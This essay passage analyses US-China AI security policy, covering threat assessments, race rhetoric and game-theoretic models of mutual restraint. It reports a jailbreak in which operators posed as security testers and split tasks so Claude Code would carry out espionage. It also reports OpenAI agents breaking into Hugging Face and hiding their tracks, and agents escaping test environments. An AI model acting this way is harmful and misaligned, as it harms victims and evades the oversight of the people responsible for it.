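Every edition of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* describes China as an actor with aims and plans, and AI mostly as something that China, Russia or a criminal uses. The wording on AI has changed more than the wording on China. In 2023 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were spreading faster than companies and governments could "prevent dangerous outcomes". The 2024 edition has a similar but milder sentence, which says that governments struggle to shape norms on civil liberties,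 privacy and ethics. It moves the dangers into a list of unintended consequences, from deepfakes to AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons, most of which are things people would do with AI. CyberScoop reported at the time that intelligence officials considered the accelerating pace of innovation a growing threat in itself.

The 2025 edition of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, the first of Donald Trump's second term, had no technology chapter. Its chapters covered criminals and terrorists, four hostile states, and cooperation among those states. AI appears in the China chapter, where ODNI wrote that Beijing almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Deepfakes and chemical weapons can come from anywhere, but when the threat is a Chinese plan to lead in AI, the obvious response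 is to stay ahead of China.

The March 2026 edition of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) was the first of the four to give AI its own section. It says it is essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used", then discusses the advantages of American leadership in the next paragraph. Later, it says that military and intelligence uses of AI require careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before wide deployment. It does not explain how control might fail or what the spy agencies would do about it. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says the assessment treats AI as a force running through all the other threats, not as a separate actor.

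Timing explains some of this brevity, since ODNI used information available up to 14 March 2026, four months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But the broad priorities would probably have been similar with a later cutoff. ODNI listed the top concerns for the American homeland as organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition among major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. China falls under major power competition and AI is not on the list, so neither is the top priority. Beijing doesn't put the United States or AI first either.

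The tone towards China has also softened. ODNI wrote in 2026 that Beijing wanted a stable economic relationship and that rival powers would sometimes have overlapping interests, citing the Busan Agreement that followed a Trump-Xi meeting in October 2025. Some American hawks thought ODNI had been too gentle. A generally favourable review in The National Interest (2026) still accused it of hedging on specific cyber operations that hostile states were already carrying out.

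### Chinese hackers and an American model

The charge of hedging has some basis. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) named two Chinese hacking campaigns. Volt Typhoon gained access to critical infrastructure in advance, so that it could be attacked in a crisis, and Salt Typhoon got into American telecommunications networks. The 2026 cyber chapter names neither, though ODNI kept the judgment that China was the most active and persistent cyber threat. It expected Chinese cyberattacks to cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan. American officials can describe this danger in detail, including the hackers, the networks and the likely occasion for an attack.

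Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, described an operation that the company had detected in September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases.

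The operators chose the targets and told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate cybersecurity company. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

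The evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, and outside security researchers complained that it had not published the technical traces they needed to check its account. Anthropic had some interest in showing that its technology was powerful and that China was dangerous, though the report was also an embarrassing admission about its own product. If the account is right, Chinese intelligence used an American model in a way that its maker failed to prevent. An American official could conclude that China was the problem, or that companies were releasing agents they could not secure.

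Officials don't always know whether a foreign state is involved in an AI-enabled attack. At the Senate hearing on the 2026 assessment, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, described an extortion operation the previous August that used an AI tool against governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One described the operation as run by China. The date and targets match a case in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report, but Anthropic attributed that case to a cybercriminal and did not name a state. If it was the same case, a criminal's misuse of AI was misreported as a Chinese attack. Such a mistake matters because criminal misuse is one of the few AI dangers on which the two governments might work together.

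### Weapons and surveillance

The American security establishment worries more about how China's military will use AI than about the AI malfunctioning. In 2024 ODNI listed missile guidance, target identification and autonomous systems among the AI applications the People's Liberation Army was researching. In 2025 it added that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to produce fake news, imitate people and support attack networks.

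The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), found that China had been catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). Other parts of the report could support different policies. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) highlighted the warning that China's build-up directly threatened Americans' security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the Pentagon had dropped the language of a looming challenge and emphasized Trump's efforts to stabilize relations. The Pentagon also found that Beijing had "no appetite" for talks on nuclear arms control, so an official who reads the report will not expect much from talks on AI limits.

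The Pentagon has come closer than the intelligence agencies to ranking the dangers of China and AI. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. An American officer who wanted slower deployment would face much the same argument as a counterpart in China.

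Surveillance was once a bigger part of the American case against China. In 2023 Haines reported that Beijing was enlisting Chinese companies to help monitor and censor its critics abroad, and that China's technology industry was a key supplier of surveillance equipment to other governments. The next year ODNI called Chinese AI companies world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. Exhibitors at the Beijing fair were selling such products. By 2026 the subject had faded. Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI's role in election interference, disinformation or the advance of autocracy in either the new assessment or the hearing. It linked the omission to the Trump administration's dismantling of efforts against misinformation. A change of government can thus remove a danger from a threat assessment even as the technology behind it improves.

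### The charge that China is careless

In their 2023 essay, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Drexel and Kelley argued that accidents were the biggest risk from Chinese AI, more than weapons or the export of surveillance. They cited Beijing's lax attitude to technological hazards and its long record of mismanaging crises. A government that hides bad news could allow an AI accident to grow until its effects spread beyond China.

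Their argument is useful because it gives accidents as much weight as rivalry. It also gives Washington a reason to want better safety practices in Chinese laboratories, even if it hopes those laboratories fall behind. But a record of mishandling epidemics or industrial accidents is only indirect evidence about AI, and the most serious known cases of AI agents escaping their test environments have since come from American companies. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, suggests that Chinese leaders probably think an uncontrollable model is most likely to come from an American laboratory that rushes a release to satisfy investors. This is an inference, but it agrees with what the *Qiushi* commentator Zhong wrote in July 2026.

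Secrecy would still matter if a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident. The American companies disclosed their accidents, sometimes under pressure from victims, and journalists and outside researchers then examined what had happened. It's less certain that a Chinese company would be free to disclose an accident.

### The language of a race

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to advise it on China, around the time of the debate on China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Mike Kuiken, a commissioner, explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that the commission's task was to watch both China and the executive branch. It has 12 members, and a Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing.

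In November 2024 the commission made 32 recommendations and, SpaceNews reported, called for urgent measures against Chinese advances in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and space. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people at all mental tasks. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret. AGI is the kind of system that many safety researchers fear most, and the commission recommended racing towards it because of China.

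The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered very little evidence that China was itself racing for AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who publicly argued that it was, also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI to the American military. China's own plans made clear that it wanted to lead in AI, but a plan to spread AI through industry is different from a crash programme to build a machine that surpasses people. A government that confuses the two may start a race for AGI because it wrongly believes one is already under way.

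The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission maintained its stance in its next report, the *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), which all 12 members approved. This time a leading proposal concerned quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the commission's claim that whoever leads in quantum and AI will "control the encryption of the digital economy". Unanimity among appointees of both parties suggests that fear of China leading in these technologies would outlast a change of president.

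The White House adopted the same language in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and the introduction compares the contest to the space race. The administration wanted to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and get other countries to adopt American technology. It also proposed to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set rules for AI.

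Commentators on the race often leave out the plan's passage on control. The administration acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed a research programme on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on ways of controlling AI systems. It also wanted the government to test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The administration presented better control as a way to use AI more widely and never considered that it might be a reason to slow down. Xi had combined winning with control in much the same way in his remarks to the Politburo three months earlier.

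### "The Chinese won't pause"

By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, later endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, urging Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. At a public event on 8 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was to lead the American side in the AI talks with Beijing, rejected a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

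Bessent gave a fuller version of the argument in a CNBC interview after the Shenzhen summit in November, according to a Reuters account in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. He saw no contradiction between this and the agreement that people should be involved in major military decisions, which he considered unrelated to competition.

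Bessent's argument holds only if China is unwilling to slow down and losing the lead would do more harm than continuing at full speed. Some evidence supports the first condition. The Party's domestic writing rejects slowing AI for the sake of safety, and in 2023 American intelligence agencies judged that Beijing would not accept nuclear negotiations that locked in an American or Russian advantage. A country that is behind has little reason to accept limits that keep it there. But Beijing's attitude to limits seems to depend on what they would restrict. ODNI reported in 2026 that fear of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, was probably leading China to focus on arms control talks about the shield's space-based parts. Bessent's claim also concerns a unilateral pause, while the letter's signatories wanted an international effort. The Center for American Progress points out that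 his remark assumed Beijing would not cooperate on governance, so Chinese cooperation could in principle change the conclusion.

The other premise is weaker. A lead can help against Chinese hackers if the best American models find and repair weaknesses before Chinese models can exploit them. But it does not protect against an accident in the leading country. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and being ahead of China neither prevented the break-in nor made it easier to stop. Hurrying to stay ahead may also make an American company more likely to cause such an accident.

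Bessent also told CNBC that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. If so, the United States might be able to slow down a little without losing its lead. Bessent could reply that the gap is smaller in models than in chips, and the Pentagon's finding that China was catching up in generative AI would support him. But if he argues both that China is far enough behind to show American policy is working and that it is too close for the United States to be cautious, he needs to explain which kind of lead he means in each case.

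The administration's conduct suggests more fear of the technology than Bessent's remarks do. According to the Center for American Progress, by September the administration had created what amounted to a secret licensing system for frontier models. It applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which kept them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were exempt, partly because American technology companies had resisted restrictions on them. The government was therefore restricting American models more tightly than the Chinese models it had called dangerous. This makes sense if officials were most afraid of the most capable models, regardless of who built them.

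### Whose race it is

Some critics see the Chinese threat largely as an excuse. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in 2023 that companies used an arms race with China to resist regulation at home. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on the Action Plan, for example, OpenAI warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data while American companies could not train their models on copyrighted material. It also asked for relief from state AI laws. Both requests would have helped OpenAI against American authors and regulators, regardless of their effect on competition with China.

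The Center for American Progress describes two races, one between companies within each country and one between the countries. An agreement with Beijing would not remove OpenAI's reasons to hurry when Anthropic is about to release a new model. Domestic rules could slow both companies, but each would then cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down. Executives can therefore use that competition to defend a pace set largely by their rivals at home.

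The race with China can be real even if companies profit from warning about it. Chinese hackers had entered American networks long before AI companies were selling chatbots. The charge that China is just an excuse also fits the events of September 2026 less well than those of 2025. By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace, while the Treasury secretary said slowing down was impossible. Amodei still favoured chip restrictions on China because he feared both China and the technology.

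Others in and around government consider accidents as serious a risk as hostile use. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, published an assessment commissioned by the State Department. It named weaponisation and loss of control as the two main catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and recommended strict limits on the computing power used to train models. The department did not adopt it as policy. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, has called the Hugging Face attack the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control could look like. She thinks the United States could influence China by showing honestly what it has observed.

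The Center for American Progress makes the case most directly, arguing in response to Bessent that serious talks on pacing require only that both governments understand how bad a loss of control could be, not that they trust each other. This is probably right about starting talks but less convincing about an agreement to slow down, which would also require each government to believe that the other was keeping its word. Without that belief, an American official could fully accept the danger and still refuse to stop first.

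### Treasury and Commerce

The administration was also divided over how to treat China. Bessent speaks for Washington on AI talks, but the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick administers the chip controls that Beijing most resents. After the spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Bessent spoke publicly about differences between his department and Commerce over chip restrictions. On 20 November he played them down, telling CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", as The Straits Times reported.

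The split between Treasury on safety and Commerce on rivalry is not clean. In the same interview, Bessent said that tighter limits on chips and remote access were coming. But the division of labour still creates a problem for China's negotiators. Their American counterpart can discuss AI accidents with them while another department issues the next restriction, and they can't be sure which of the two better represents the president.

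### Where the two countries' rankings match

The security establishments of both countries see the other state as a determined adversary and AI mainly as something that adversary may use. Their intelligence services say little about loss of control. None of Chen Yixin's six dangers concerned it, and ODNI gave it a sentence or two. In both countries, the people who work directly on the technology tend to rank this risk higher. China's internet regulator put extreme loss of control second among five risks, and American AI companies endorsed the letter on pacing. On each side, some writers blame the other country for the danger of an accident, and some officials fear that slowing down would help it.

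The most important difference is what each government is protecting. Chen, the Chinese minister, put threats to political security first, especially rumours and "cognitive warfare" by hostile forces. American agencies have no equivalent duty to keep a party in power, and by 2026 they had largely dropped AI-made disinformation from their public descriptions of the threat. A proposal to cooperate against deepfakes would therefore address Chen's first concern, but one that Washington had stopped emphasizing. It would also raise the question of whether the Party's critics counted as hostile forces.

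Washington believes it is ahead and fears losing its lead, while Beijing believes that Washington is holding it back. China's AI Safety Governance Framework therefore lists export controls as an AI risk, while American officials treat them as part of the defence. In the American assessments, China is a competitor because of what it may soon be able to do, whereas Chen saw American models as already a threat to Chinese infrastructure.

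ODNI reported in all four editions that Chinese leaders saw American policy as an effort to contain China and undermine Party rule. In 2024 it called such views among adversaries "misinterpretations" of steps meant to deter aggression, and warned that they could complicate communication in a crisis. The following year the White House published a plan to win the AI race, which gave Chinese officials another reason to believe their interpretation.

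## How mutual suspicion makes a safety proposal look like a threat

When American intelligence agencies described Chinese fears of containment as "misinterpretations", they assumed that Beijing should see American intentions as Washington does. Secretary of State Dean Acheson made a similar assumption in 1949 about the treaty that created NATO. He told senators that it concerned only armed aggression, and that any country claiming to be its target should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used this exchange to show that officials who know their own weapons are defensive assume a rival knows it too, and so take any objection as proof of bad intentions.

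### The security dilemma and the assurance game

The American political scientist Robert Jervis wrote a classic article on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a war. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid foreign coasts and stop foreign trade. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat, but they often overlooked that their own fleet already threatened German colonies and trade. AI models can similarly be used for both defense and attack, since a model that finds weaknesses in American networks for engineers to repair can also find them in Chinese networks.

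A proposal to limit AI can change the balance between two countries. A freeze on larger models would preserve the leader's advantage, and even an exchange of test results could show a rival where a model is weak. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former US officials' view that safety talks gave Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese intelligence officer could use these officials' argument for talks to argue against holding them.

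Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau to explain why states may fail to act on a common interest. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, which is the outcome they all like best. Each hunter's second choice is to catch a rabbit while the others keep waiting, his third is for everybody to chase rabbits, and his last is to be left waiting alone. A hunter has no reason to leave if the others stay, but if he doubts them he will go after a rabbit. If he tells them so, he gives them a reason to leave first. In this kind of situation, called an assurance game, both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each restrains itself only if it expects the other to do so.

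Governments also cannot bind their successors. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security advisor, recalled urging the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue with China, but said they did not seem particularly interested. Biden's officials may have been sincere with Beijing, but they couldn't promise anything beyond January 2025.

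Officials can also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Bessent's argument against a pause similarly leaves out the possibility that both countries would pause.

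### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate how confident a government may need to be in its rival's restraint before restraining itself. Two governments each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. Each receives 4 if both restrain themselves, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it restrains itself alone. Two further losses may apply. A government that restrains itself while the other races loses an extra s, for instance because the winner gains military superiority. Both governments lose d from accidents if either races.

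| One government's payoff | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains itself | 4 | −s − d |
| It races | 3 − d | 2 − d |

Let p be the chance, in this government's estimate, that its rival will restrain itself. If the rival does, restraint is better than racing by 4 − (3 − d), or 1 + d. If the rival races, restraint is worse by (2 − d) − (−s − d), or 2 + s. The accident cost cancels out here because the rival's racing imposes it anyway. Restraint therefore pays if p(1 + d) is greater than (1 − p)(2 + s), which rearranges to:

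p > (2 + s) / (3 + s + d)

| Extra loss from restraint alone (s) | Accident cost (d) | Restraint pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the first case, a government that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back will still race. If both think so, each ends up with 2, although both wanted 4 and thought the other would probably cooperate. Governments are more willing to hold back if they fear the accident and less willing if they fear exploitation. With s at 4, d would have to reach 5 before a government would hold back against a rival it thought equally likely to race or not. If a government is certain that its rival will race, holding back is never the better choice, however bad the accident, because the accident will happen either way.

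Detecting a violation early would reduce the advantage of breaking an AI agreement. In the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the first side to break an agreement might have only about an even chance of winning the race that follows if the other side finds out quickly. If the other side finds out late, the violator may already have a decisive lead.

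Some analysts think the assurance game is the wrong model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. It argues that countries care about their capability relative to a rival's, and that the risk of domination is immediate while the risk from misaligned AI lies in the future. The illustration could reflect this by raising the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5. If d, the loss from an accident, were zero, each country would then do better by racing whatever the other did, and trust would not help. But if d is greater than 1, restraint is still the best reply to restraint. Which game the two governments are in therefore depends partly on how bad they think an accident would be.

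Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model of two states deciding whether to race towards AI far beyond human ability. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If leaders think losing control would do little harm, both states race, especially when they are nearly level. If leaders expect more harm, the states face a trust problem like that of the hunters, and if they expect very great harm, each would pause even if the other did not. The illustration can't produce this last result, because in it one state racing alone causes the full harm of an accident. Roussel and colleagues consider the room for a mutual pause limited at present, but think it is growing as more people take the danger seriously. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers work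 for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on such AI until scientists agree that it is safe.

The illustration leaves out much that matters in diplomacy. Its governments choose once and simultaneously, whereas real ones deal with each other for decades and can reward or punish past conduct. Jervis points out that they can also break a large bargain into small steps, so that a betrayal does little harm. The illustration gives each government a single set of preferences, but the US Treasury and Commerce departments want different things from Beijing, and a deal that benefits either country may still hurt a president, a ministry or a company. No one knows the true payoffs, either. Officials have to guess how likely an accident is and how much a lead is worth, and estimate p by guessing what the rival's officials have guessed.

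### Words, costly signals and the first step

Jervis suggests that a government wanting cooperation should stress what it would gain from mutual restraint and play down what it would gain by cheating. But a government planning to cheat would say the same things. Andrew Kydd, also a political scientist, worked out when actions can be more convincing than statements. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain and test his model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

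In Kydd's model, a benign player prefers to return cooperation and a hostile one prefers to exploit it. Each player knows its own type but not the other's, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the other being benign. They play two rounds, which may differ in importance. Both types lose the same amount if they cooperate and the other doesn't, but only a hostile player gives up a gain by cooperating, so benign players are always somewhat more willing to take the risk. If the first round matters very little, even a hostile player will cooperate, to win trust and then cheat when more is at stake. If it matters too much, even a benign player will refuse. A costly signal is a step between these extremes that a benign player will risk but a hostile one won't imitate.

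That range can be narrow, as a calculation from the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes print shows. If each player puts the chance that the other is benign at 25 per cent, the first round has to be worth between 50 and 100 per cent as much as the second. If they put it at 10 per cent, the range is 20 to 25 per cent. The range never quite disappears, which is why Kydd concluded that states seeking only security can reassure one another however little trust they start with. Offensive realists, who believe that states must assume the worst about each other, reply that the right first step rarely exists in practice.

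Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players recognized each other most easily when the first round was moderately important. But they cooperated far less often than his model implies, and low initial trust made cooperation substantially harder. Laboratory games are weak evidence of how governments behave, though there is little reason to expect officials responsible for national security to be more trusting than the participants.

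Most signals between the United States and China have carried little risk for the sender. Xi Jinping risks little by saying abroad that AI must remain under human control. Chen Yixin's September article is stronger evidence because in it he told Chinese officials what to do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), one US official believed the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks. The newspaper summarized the article as a warning about runaway AI capabilities, but Chen had not listed those, so the official may have read American worries into it.

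Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models cost an American company sales, so they are stronger evidence that Washington fears AI than any speech would be. They also kept foreigners from using a powerful hacking tool. Beijing could reasonably see the restrictions as caution or as an attempt to keep the technology for the United States.

### How hostility changes the race itself

Distrust can make AI development more dangerous even when there is no agreement to break. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that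 its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity, n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. With two teams, μ at 1 and full enmity (e = 1), each chooses 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity halves while the technology and the teams' abilities stay the same, both choose complete safety and the chance falls to zero.

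In the same two-team case, if every team knows how capable all the teams are, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent at full enmity and from zero to about 42 per cent at half enmity. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Exchanging data on the abilities of new models to build confidence could therefore speed up the race if the data showed the two countries to be nearly level. The result doesn't apply to exchanges of safety techniques, which the model does not include, so negotiators would be wise to consider which kind of information they are sharing. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

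### Why Beijing might see a "trap"

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American diplomatic initiative involving limits on a capability "as being a trap". The newspaper published the interview on 11 May 2026, when both governments were considering new talks, and used his remark to explain why the 2024 Geneva talks had turned so quickly to export controls. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who wrote about the AI dialogue for ChinaTalk before the September summit, also suspects that Beijing may see ambitious proposals as a covert way to contain China's rise.

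Both are Americans describing Chinese thinking, and Sullivan served in the government whose approach the Chinese delegation had rebuffed. But a Chinese scholar, Xiao (2026), gives a similar account in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*. She says that both governments first judge any cooperative initiative politically, by asking whether it gives the other side an advantage, and that many in China suspect that American language about security hides an intention to contain the country. In the terms of the illustration, a trap is an offer in which China would restrain itself and the United States would not, so Beijing sees a low p and a high s.

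Sullivan also gave a different explanation in the same interview. He said Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at all intellectual tasks, so warnings about loss of control seemed abstract to them. That would mean a low d, which calls for a different remedy from distrust. Evidence of accidents can persuade a government that a danger is real, as it seems to have persuaded China's internet regulator, but the same accidents gave Beijing no reason to think that Washington would keep a promise.

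American officials suspect China in much the same way. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in 2024, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that his side had taken the presidents' mandate seriously while the Chinese played for "geopolitical advantage". He thought Beijing might now see American calls for a slowdown as a chance to keep spreading its own commercial models worldwide. But he also said that more Chinese researchers took the risks seriously and that China's leaders were speaking about them more openly.

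Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI community struggle to believe that China is concentrating on practical applications. Some wonder if this is a "fake out" to hide a secret programme. If Americans take the absence of visible evidence as a sign of concealment, nothing China does can reassure them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

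### The side that is behind

Kimmel thinks China appears to be racing for nuclear parity with the United States so that it will not have to negotiate limits from a weaker position, and he expects the same in AI. Roussel and colleagues model a similar case, which they call "Subversion". The leader fears a catastrophe and pauses, while the follower sees a small chance to overtake the leader and keeps going. An American official who thinks China is in the follower's position will see a pause as helping China.

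But a freeze can still appeal to a country that is behind. If it expects the gap to grow, it should prefer a freeze now to one next year. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks as an American official, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of top Chinese laboratories had complained of a shortage of computing power, and some said they might never catch up. Chinese reluctance makes more sense if Beijing expects to close the gap or doubts that the Americans would stop.

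How much China would lose also depends on what the limits cover. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another American think tank, told the newspaper that the Chinese see several AI races instead of one, and care most about using AI throughout the economy. A limit on only the most advanced models should then hurt China fairly little. Remler doubts that China lacks interest in those models, and thinks it has fallen behind unintentionally. If he is right, such a limit would hurt China much more.

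Weakness can also be useful in bargaining. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing emphasizes that it is behind and wins concessions. Washington now believes this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization and again in the cyber negotiations under President Barack Obama. Jervis argues more generally that a government that seems to have no choice but to cooperate invites its partner to demand more. American officials who speak urgently about AI catastrophe may therefore lead Beijing to demand more in return for an agreement, even if they are honest about the danger.

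The country in the lead also has reasons to refuse a slowdown. In September 2026 Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that regulation could cede ground to China, according to the Los Angeles Times. American officials faced a similar argument over the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recalls that opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters said that letting the Soviets get the bomb first would make catastrophe almost certain. The larger a country believes its margin to be, the longer it can wait before responding to a rival.

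### When a malfunction looks like an attack

Safety cooperation is meant to help with accidents, but LaRoche warned that officials may mistake an accident for an attack. Xiao adds in *Beyond the AI Race* that AI systems work so quickly that officials have little time to investigate before they respond.

Suppose a Chinese power company finds an American AI agent in its network, and the traces look the same whether somebody sent the agent or it broke in by itself. Officials will then fall back on what they already believed. Someone who would have put the chance of an American attack at 80 per cent before seeing the traces should still put it at 80 per cent afterwards.

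Evidence of a real AI malfunction may even look like evidence of a deliberate attack. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, notes that the nearly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated their intrusion and then covered their tracks. Investigators would ordinarily take coordination and concealment as signs of human attackers. An explanation from Washington might not help much, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it a malfunction. The explanation would become more convincing only if it came with what Kydd calls a costly signal, such as the release of the company's internal records.

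The victims of the Hugging Face break-in and of the takeover of a German programmers' website were not Chinese, so neither case shows how Beijing would react to an intrusion in China. China's intelligence ministry did not present the agents on the German website as an American operation, but it might react less calmly if it found the same agents in a Chinese power grid. If Chinese officials wrongly concluded that the United States had attacked them, they would think it less likely to keep its next promise, even after the incident was over.

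### Whether trust has to come first

Xiao argues in her March 2026 essay that the two countries also understand trust differently. Western security practice, she writes, often treats trust as something that rules, mechanisms and transparency can gradually build, while Chinese diplomacy more commonly treats it as a precondition for cooperation. On the Chinese view, formal cooperation on sensitive technology between governments that deeply distrust each other may bring more risk than benefit.

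Some of China's conduct fits her description. Kimmel recalls that Beijing suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after then US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the US defence secretary's call on a line meant for such crises. Xiao's example of the other approach is the Soviet Union, which set up hotlines and signed arms control agreements with the United States at the height of their rivalry.

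But China has also made agreements with a government it distrusts. In November 2024, despite the failure in Geneva, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The two governments held another AI dialogue in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), while American officials were still accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. The narrow cooperation that Xiao favours would not require prior trust either. China may therefore be insisting on trust partly as a bargaining position, which lets Beijing ask for better treatment before it agrees to anything.

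Americans don't always rely on rules to create trust, either. The Los Angeles Times reported that before Xi's September visit, Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate with China on AI, and top officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. These officials were using distrust as a reason not to begin negotiating. Rules can also fail to create trust once they exist. In 2015 Obama and Xi promised not to support the cybertheft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on judging intent, which neither government trusted the other to do.

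Kydd's model is consistent with both views. A government needs some trust to take the first step, and a well-chosen step can create more. The laboratory results give the Chinese view some support, since people who started with little trust found it hard to build any. If neither country had wanted to let AI control its nuclear weapons anyway, a hostile government could have signed the Peru agreement as readily as a well-meaning one, and signing it revealed little about either side's intentions. Sullivan still valued it as "a breaking of the seal". A more revealing step would require both governments to sacrifice something, and in AI that probably means chips or models.

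## Chip controls, model copying and spying as causes of distrust

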